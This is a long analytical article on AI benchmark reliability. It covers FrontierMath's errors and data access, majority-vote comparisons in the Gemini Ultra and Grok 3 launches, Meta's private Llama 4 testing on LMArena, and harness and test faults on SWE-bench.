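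Such a test would have detected only severe cheating. If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 points lower for the difference to be statistically significant. Epoch AI also couldn't run the December version of o3, which never went on sale. The arrangement therefore leaves modest doubt about OpenAI's scores, and it was more clearly unfair to OpenAI's rivals, who had no access to the problems.

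### What 25% showed about mathematical ability

Even an accurate 25% would have been hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced o3, Glazer expected a model with that score to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A few months later, a former Olympiad silver medallist who had tried o3-mini wrote in the essay on FrontierMath that, as far as they knew, the model couldn't solve any recent Olympiad problem.

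One question in the essay, from a Hungarian school contest, is whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes a jump of each positive whole-number length exactly once. Four Hungarian ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved it. After many tries, o3-mini still got even the final yes-or-no answer wrong.

Yet similar models compared well with adults on FrontierMath itself. Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* reports that o4-mini did better than the average team of mathematicians in a contest the institute held to establish a human baseline. The most likely reason for the contrast is the answer format. Problems with numerical answers reward wide knowledge and accurate calculation, and a model can sometimes find the number without being able to prove that it is right. Most Olympiad-level contest problems and most research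 require a proof. The essay's tests used only the ordinary chat interface, and its author accepted, after reading Glazer's comment, that OpenAI's more expensive settings might do better. The models also dated from early 2025, and later ones have gone far beyond school contests. But even the benchmark's main developer had badly misjudged what a score on it implied about other mathematics.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

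At launch, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and used 10% as a cautious upper estimate. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count, published on 12 June after human checks. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. This left 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

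The original estimate was therefore too low by a factor of six. Some errors were in the questions, and others were in the answers or the checking software. One public problem contained a misprint, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed. Epoch AI repaired a faulty checking program for a Tier 4 problem in January 2026, and five results from OpenAI's models went up when it regraded them.

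The corrections generally raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts. They don't explain the o3 discrepancy, because OpenAI and Epoch AI both used uncorrected problems. Both sets of scores probably understated what the models could do, since even an independent evaluator can mark correct answers wrong when the problems contain errors.

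The errors also affect a forecast that Epoch AI made in October 2025. Across all its runs of all models, 57% of the problems in the first three tiers had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that further attempts would raise this to no more than 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was beyond the models of the time. But 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal. Models could still have solved some of these, since not every error makes the official answer unreachable, but errors may explain much of what looked too hard for the models.

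Tier 4 is now saturated. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the uncorrected version in late 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve almost all of the corrected version, although the exact figures in OpenAI's launch table have changed.

### FrontierMath Erdős: problems nobody had solved

A benchmark of solved problems can't go beyond what its writers know. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, drawn from the hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these questions, chose from 652 that remained open, picking the ones he considered most interesting and apparently most difficult. If a person had solved any of the 68, the solution would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

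Because the conjectures have no answer key, the model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours and no human help. These rules address omissions in companies' announcements. When a company says its model has solved an open problem, it rarely discloses how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, how much the attempts cost or how much mathematicians guided them.

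A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. A difference of two conjectures is too small by itself to rank the models. But GPT-6 Astra resolved the same two conjectures in every additional attempt, six for one and four for the other, so those results were not luck.

GPT-6 Astra also resolved three more conjectures in attempts outside the official rules, though all the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three came from a question Erdős first asked in 1931: how small can the largest of n positive whole numbers be if no two different selections from them have the same sum? The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) meet this condition, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.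 GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for suitable n, the fraction can be as small as one likes. That solution cost $405 in the main run, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score.

The 3% score is far below the near-perfect Tier 4 result, but it doesn't place the model below people, because the human score on these 68 conjectures was zero. Bloom chose them from problems that mathematicians had not solved, in many cases after decades of work. A model that failed all 68 would therefore do no worse than the mathematicians who have tried them.

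The 3% doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than mathematicians either. People solved many of Erdős's other questions, which this selection excludes. It also excludes the ones that AI had already solved, including a famous problem about distances between points in the plane, so the score leaves out some of AI's best results. The format probably lowers the models' scores too, because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on known theorems that aren't yet in Lean's library. The benchmark also supplies the questions, so it doesn't test the ability to find the right question, which is the harder part of much of mathematics.

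First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, selects problems in the opposite way. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. On the other three, the systems did fall short of the mathematicians who had solved them. But that comparison favours people by design, because contributors supplied only problems they had solved.

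## Gemini Ultra and Grok 3: comparing models that were given different numbers of attempts

Outsiders had to work out how much computation OpenAI used to get o3's score. In two other disputed launches, the company stated how many attempts its model had taken, but compared it with a model given a different number. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had passed human experts on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, using a method that samples 32 answers to each question. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart in which Grok 3, given 64 answers per question, beat an OpenAI model given only one.

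### The arithmetic of majority voting

Take a question with two possible answers and a model that picks the right one with probability p, independently on each try. With 64 samples, the right answer needs at least 33 votes to win, if a tie counts as a failure. The chance of that is

P = Σ C(64, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁴⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 33 to k = 64

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 64 samples are right. If p is 0.6, the vote is right about 93% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right about 4% of the time. Voting turns a slight tendency into near-certainty, whether the tendency is towards the right answer or the wrong one.

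The effect of voting on a whole test's score therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. It would average 56% with one attempt and about 75% with voting. If the two kinds of question were equally common, voting would lower its score from 50% to 49%.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. On the AIME, the American contest that xAI used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model gets the right answer in only 30% of its samples, that answer will still usually win the vote, provided that the errors are scattered enough that no wrong answer comes up nearly as often.

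Voting is a legitimate method. It doesn't require the answer key, unlike a rule that gives credit if any attempt is right, and a customer willing to pay for 64 answers can use it too. But it makes a comparison misleading when only one of the scores being compared uses it. In the first example above, a tester could run the same model with and without voting, label the results as two rival products and report a lead of 19 points.

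### Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU

MMLU has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), says Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, up from a previous best of 86.4%, and was the first model to reach human-expert performance on the test. OpenAI had reported the 86.4% score for GPT-4 from a "5-shot" run, in which the prompt contains five solved examples and the model answers once. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% in a 5-shot run.

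Google's 90.04% came from a more elaborate procedure. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If the most common answer had a large enough share of the votes, that answer counted. If not, the model fell back on its single most likely answer, given without any written reasoning. Google chose the required share separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions, a separate set intended for tuning of this kind. It also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, and an appendix compares several methods:

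| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 (OpenAI's figure) |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Majority vote of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | About 87.3 |
| Vote of 32, with the fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 leads by two to three points in the 5-shot run and in the plain vote, and the models are level when each gives its most likely answer. Gemini Ultra leads only when the vote includes the fallback. Google's main results table includes GPT-4's score under that procedure, 87.29%, so a careful reader could make a fair comparison and find that Gemini Ultra leads by 2.75 points. The running text instead uses GPT-4's 5-shot score of 86.4%, which mixes two methods and increases the lead to 3.6 points.

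Ordinary voting raised Gemini Ultra's score by only one point, and the fallback added another five, or about 700 questions. Google's explanation is that written reasoning can make a model's answers worse when its samples disagree, so the model does better with its first choice. That is plausible, but the fallback did not raise GPT-4's score, and it is a little odd that Gemini Ultra so often got a question right without written reasoning and wrong with it. This might happen if a model was poor at written reasoning or had memorized some of the answers, although Google reports that it searched its training data for test questions and removed them. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

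Google's procedure is a legitimate way to improve Gemini Ultra's performance. It is weaker evidence that Gemini Ultra was the better model, because Google devised the method and gave the most prominence to the one setting in which its model was ahead. With the same freedom, OpenAI might have found a method that suited GPT-4.

Google made a less even-handed comparison in the same document on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It reported a score of 62.4% for Gemini Ultra, more than five points above the previous best, which was 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Gemini Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-4V had one attempt. Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt, so more than half of its lead came from voting. Google also wrote that its model had beaten the previous best in five of six disciplines. With one attempt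 each, it led in four, because GPT-4V scored higher in business, 59.3% to 56.7%.

### A lead of 0.2 points over human experts

The human score that Gemini Ultra passed, 89.8%, was an estimate rather than a score anyone achieved. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) based the estimate on other exams. Many MMLU questions come from practice material for real tests, so they looked up how well a candidate at the 95th percentile does on those tests. For the US medical licensing exams, the figure was around 87%. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess". The only people they describe as answering MMLU questions were unspecialized workers hired online, who scored 34.5%.

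The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary person who performs like a top candidate in law, medicine, physics and every other subject at once. No real expert could match that breadth. The standard is less demanding in any single field, because scoring at the 95th percentile on a licensing exam is not the same as performing like an experienced practitioner. A model can also exceed the overall average while trailing the experts in many of the 57 subjects.

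Gemini Ultra's margin over the human figure was 0.24 points, or about 34 questions. The standard error of a 90% score on 14,079 questions is 0.25 points, so the margin would be within the range of chance even if that figure were exact. The human figure is only an estimate, and if guesses made up a quarter of it and were one point too low on average, correcting them would eliminate the lead.

Faulty questions are a bigger problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the full benchmark contains errors. That is about 900 questions, more than 25 times Gemini Ultra's margin. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, including one whose official answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks is to send the American army to West Africa.

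Some of the errors come from careless copying. When a question ran over several lines in its source, its second half sometimes became option A, and the original option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included. Other questions have two right answers or none, and many of the law questions don't specify which country's law applies.

Gema and colleagues also found that model rankings changed when they removed the faulty questions. On virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th to first, and its score rose from 57% to 93%. Some of the other changes are too large for the faulty questions to explain. GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on human sexuality, which removing questions could cause only if more than four-fifths of them were faulty. It seems more likely that the two runs differed in how they extracted the model's answers. The error count doesn't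 depend on these rankings, and for the subjects with the most errors, three annotators checked the same questions and largely agreed.

These errors probably understated Gemini Ultra's performance relative to experts. The human estimate is based partly on real exams, whose official answers are presumably more accurate than MMLU's copies. Suppose an expert gets 89.8% of the sound questions right and matches the official answer to a faulty one a quarter of the time. That expert would score about 85.6% on MMLU. But a model that has seen the test can also reproduce its wrong answers. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and they suggest memorization as a possible reason.

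The scores could plausibly need correcting by several points in either direction, so a 0.2-point margin can't settle whether Gemini Ultra was ahead. The evidence supports the looser claim that, with 32 samples per question, Gemini Ultra did about as well on exam questions as strong candidates do in their own subjects.

### xAI's chart for Grok 3

xAI announced Grok 3 and a smaller model, Grok 3 mini, in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the launch post, reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, which had come out a week earlier, at the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". So the post did disclose the voting, at least to readers who knew the abbreviation. The next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and leaves it unclear whether those scores used voting as well.

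The post's AIME chart also included o3-mini at high reasoning effort, OpenAI's best available model on this test. *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks* (2025), a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI employees quickly pointed out that the chart omitted o3-mini's 64-sample score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores. Its o3-mini score came from MathArena, which independently tests models on mathematics contests, so the test harness may have differed too.

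| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6 | Not on the chart |

With one attempt each, the order is reversed, with OpenAI's o3-mini first and Grok 3, the larger and supposedly stronger of xAI's two models, last. Voting recovered about 70% of the marks that Grok 3 had missed and about half of those that Grok 3 mini had missed. If it had also recovered half of o3-mini's missed marks, o3-mini would have scored 93.3%, the same as Grok 3 with voting. This is only a guess, since the chart left out o3-mini's score with voting, but it shows that the chart gave no good reason to think Grok 3 was ahead.

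It also gave no good reason to think Grok 3 was behind. Each year's AIME has two 15-question papers. Even if all the scores cover both papers, the standard error for o3-mini's 86.6% is about six points. That score is between one and two questions ahead of Grok 3 mini's and about three ahead of Grok 3's.

Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied on X on 20 February, "We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reprints his post, along with one by Boris Power of OpenAI, who called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" but saw "no need to oversell". Babuschkin had a point about the method, since OpenAI had published 64-sample votes when it launched o1, including on GPQA Diamond. But OpenAI gave both kinds of score for both o1 and o1-preview, so readers could compare the two models on the same basis. Babuschkin's reply doesn't address the complaint that xAI had left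 out one side's votes.

xAI could have filled the gap itself. o3-mini was already available, and 64 answers to 30 questions come to 1,920 answers. For its MMLU comparison, Google had collected 32 answers from GPT-4 to each of some 14,000 questions, more than 450,000 in all.

Giving every model the same number of attempts would not have made the comparison entirely fair, though, because a model set to high reasoning effort may work through a long chain of reasoning before giving its one answer, while another model might produce several answers for the same money. A participant in the argument who posts as Teortaxes, and who had made a chart of the scores, thought that Grok looked good on it and that OpenAI's use of compute behind o3-mini's single attempt deserved more scrutiny. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom TechCrunch cites, made the more general point that nobody outside the companies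 knew how much computation or money each model's best score had required. A chart of scores against cost would have addressed both complaints.

xAI also had better evidence that it didn't need voting to use. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench. The claim that xAI had roughly caught up with OpenAI's small reasoning model was therefore reasonable. The 2025 AIME was a poor choice of proof.

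Outsiders could do little to check xAI's scores at the time, because xAI said both models were still in training and had not yet opened them to developers. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* later listed the small model at 78% on a set of mock AIME problems. The questions are different, so this is only a rough check, but the score is much closer to xAI's single-attempt 82% than to the 90.8% from voting.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a separate score for each setting. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the model scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several copies working together, according to Scientific American. The setting again changed the score by more than the gap between many rival models. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* combined results from MathArena and its own tests on contest problems, where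 the evaluators rather than the companies chose the settings. Grok 4 scored 88%, three points above the previous best, shared by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

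## Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard: testing many versions and publishing the best

Google and xAI raised their scores by sampling one model many times. A developer can also train many versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best result. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited a high score on LMArena, the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots. The version that earned the score differed from the one people could download. Researchers soon reported that Meta had privately tested about 27 versions on the site before the launch.

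### How votes become a rating

University researchers launched the site as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had collected about three million votes by spring 2025.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports and online gaming. Each chatbot gets one number, R, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one chatbot beats the other:

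P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their contests, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%. Leads near the top are much smaller. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. A few points can therefore move a model several places.

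The leaderboard has no answer key, so a visitor may well prefer a friendly, confident answer that is wrong. It also has no human baseline, because people vote on the answers but never write any. A model in first place has beaten other chatbots, but this isn't evidence that it matches a person at any task.

### Two versions of Maverick

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote in his launch post that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The blogger Simon Willison, who reprinted the post, missed the word "experimental" and first reported the ranking as Maverick's in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction. Meta's wording, like xAI's "cons@64" label, was accurate but easy to overlook.

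Arena responded within days in a statement that Willison also reprinted, saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. It released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the unmodified, downloadable version to the site and promised to update its policies. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, Arena also decided to score only the unmodified version from then on. That version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

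The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released Maverick was 32nd on the leaderboard by 12 April, but that the differences between models were often marginal. That rank probably understates the model's ability. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The two lists cover different models, but the released Maverick seems to have done better on tests than in the leaderboard's votes.

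The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel as saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Al-Dahle said that differences between cloud services made Meta's results difficult for others to replicate, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

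In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports, and he disagreed with Meta's focus on language models. He was therefore hardly a neutral witness, but his description fits what Meta did on Arena.

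Even if Meta switched versions between tests, this did not inflate every score. Epoch AI and Vals AI each ran GPQA Diamond on Maverick and got scores close to Meta's. A company can therefore report reliable results on one benchmark and misleading results on another in the same launch.

### Counting the private tests

Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes. To count them, Singh and colleagues ran a script from January to March 2025 that entered about 150 contests a day and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the survey should not have affected the ratings. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's, compared with 10 for Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

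This count is approximate because it relies on models' replies about who made them, which can be wrong. Some experimental systems from Arena's own staff, for instance, replied that they were ChatGPT. For seven of Meta's 27 models, the evidence is four replies or fewer. Fourteen others named Meta or Llama more than 20 times each, and Arena did not dispute the total in its published response.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. The team combined its survey with public and private records covering about two million contests and 243 models. They could not see the private models' ratings, so it isn't known whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27, or even one of them.

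### How much luck adds

Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good. Their ratings would still differ, because each rating depends on a limited number of votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error after n votes is

SE ≈ 347 / √n

which comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. A single rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 27 is almost certain to be too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 is expected to be 2.0 standard errors above the true level, or about 13 points. That would raise its apparent win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%, but it could be worth several places on a crowded leaderboard.

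Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were no evidence of a real difference. The experiment matters because it shows that ordinary luck is enough to put identical models five places apart. The 17-point gap was only about one standard error of the difference between two such scores.

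This kind of luck fades as new votes arrive. If the winning version collected another 3,000 votes after its release, and Arena kept the old ones, the expected error would fall from 13 points to about six. The two sides also roughly agree on the size of the effect. For the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes, Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points and Singh and colleagues estimate 18. Their formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain for small numbers of versions, and the exact calculation gives about 14.

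### Real differences between versions

The larger disagreement is about versions that differ. Companies usually test versions with different training, and some will be truly better at winning votes. The table shows how far the highest measured rating is expected to exceed the true average of all the versions, after 3,000 votes each. The right-hand column assumes that the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value that Singh and colleagues use.

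| Versions tested | Luck alone (points) | Luck and real differences (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 |

With 27 versions, about 38 of the 42 points would come from choosing a version that voters actually prefer, so more votes would not remove that part of the lead.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one summary that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. To gain 100 points from 10 versions, a company would need a spread of about 65. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had picked the spread themselves and that the simulation contained nothing specific to Arena. The paper's one real test of different versions used two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is slightly more than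 two standard errors, so the difference was probably real, but two models are too few to estimate how much versions typically vary.

Arena also argues that a lasting gain is not a distortion, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works when the company releases the winning version, but Meta released a different version of Maverick for download. Luck alone can't plausibly explain Maverick's fall of 30 places, because picking the highest scorer among 27 equally good versions adds only about 13 points, while the top 20 models in the 2026 ratings spanned 56 points. The experimental version was very likely much better at pleasing voters, as Meta had intended it to be.

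A version can also get better at winning votes without getting better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained the same base model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively, against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy on MMLU, the exam questions Google had used to promote Gemini Ultra, was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

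Arena pointed out that another language model, rather than human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain on the leaderboard may be a different size. There would probably still be a gain, because rankings on ArenaHard closely match Arena's own. Also, 7.3% of the prompts that visitors sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Companies with more models on the site, including private ones, collect more of these prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the difference comes from which models each side counted as open. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. It gives another 29.7% for models with public weights but more restrictive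 licences, which brings the total to 38.6%.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025. But Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, and they say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study. A rule open to everyone still favours developers who know about it and have many versions to submit.

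### Rules since the dispute

In its first reply to the paper, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores hidden. Singh and colleagues had proposed publishing every private score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

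Arena went less far. It promised to state that every developer may test several versions, and to label a rating "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 in parallel. The label would come off after 2,000 new votes. Under Arena's earlier practice, a tested model could appear on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test. At that point, the best of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 16 points too high. When the label came off 2,000 votes later, the rating would still be about eight points too high. A company that tested exactly 10 versions would get no label, although its best version's rating would start about 12 points too high.

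Hays and colleagues note that a simpler solution is to leave the private votes out of the public rating. The winning version is then rated only on new votes, so its earlier luck no longer counts. They reported in March 2026 that Arena still offered private testing and published confidence intervals, but no longer allowed ties in the ranking. In 2025, models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. A reader who looks only at the rank now sees a more exact order than the votes can support.

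Developers can also get several chances by publicly submitting copies of the same model. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that one additional copy could move some models up seven or more places. They propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model receive a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. A copy that scored well by luck would then help only if the company had already ranked it above the other copy. This would remove most of the advantage of submitting copies, but a company could still tune a special version for voters.

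The votes also have weaknesses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it matters mainly to a company measuring how much better its new version is than the old one. Deliberate manipulation could do more damage. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 100,000 published Arena votes. Adding strategic votes equal to at most a tenth of the total raised some models by as many as 20 places. The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but they are not evidence that any company has carried one out.

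## SWE-bench: coding scores that depend on the harness and on faulty tests

On SWE-bench, a model has to fix a fault in real software, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. After August 2024, developers routinely reported scores on its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create that version, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also faulty.

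### From bug report to score

The tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task starts with a project's full code as it stood just before someone fixed a reported problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1).

The model receives the repository and the text of the report, but not the tests or the human fix. It uses the harness's tools to search the code, find the cause and edit the files, then submits its changes as a patch. The evaluator's software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. In this example, it checks that kernS now returns 2x/(x − 1). The second set passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the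 patch broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many tasks in the original 2023 benchmark were unfair. OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them, three to a task, and rejected 68.3%. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django, and that the developers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

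### One model, several harnesses

The harness determines how a model works through SWE-bench tasks. One popular harness, SWE-Agent, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. Others have the model write several patches and choose one.

Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A company and an outside evaluator can get very different scores for the same model without either making an error. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with Epoch AI's tools. They found that some models often failed to operate those tools, which probably explains part of the gap.

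The harness can also change which company is ahead. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares developers' scores with those CAIS measured. SWE-bench Pro, released by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS ran every model in one simple harness that offers only a command line, and ran OpenAI's models again in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

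| Model | CAIS, common harness (%) | CAIS, Codex (%) | Developer's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | Not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | Not run | 51.6 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own scores but trails it by 6.2 in the common harness. That harness isn't neutral, since it seems to suit Anthropic's models better than OpenAI's. The second column is more useful to someone who plans to use GPT-5.4 in Codex, and CAIS's scores there are within four points of OpenAI's.

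### How much 23 missing problems could matter

OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 23 would not run on its systems. If a model scores s on the 477 and would have scored t on the 23, leaving them out raises its score by

(23/500) × (s − t)

OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 on a set that omitted 23 problems. On the full set, o3 would have scored 65.9% if it had failed all 23 and 70.5% if it had solved them all. The omission could therefore have raised its score by up to 3.2 points or lowered it by up to 1.4 points.

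The real effect was probably much smaller than either limit. In a similar case, described on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems, and at least one model had solved 11 of them in other tests. Leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard by only 0.1 points. Leaving out problems was also common. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI again left out 23 for GPT-5.

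The harness mattered more to OpenAI's launch claim for o3 than the missing problems did. OpenAI called o3 the best model on SWE-bench "without building a custom model-specific scaffold". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 62.3% in an ordinary harness and 70.2% in a custom one, so o3's score was higher than Claude's in the ordinary harness but lower than its score in the custom one. However the missing problems are counted, o3 would not fall below 62.3%.

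### Tests that reject correct code

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and picked out 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these. OpenAI reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

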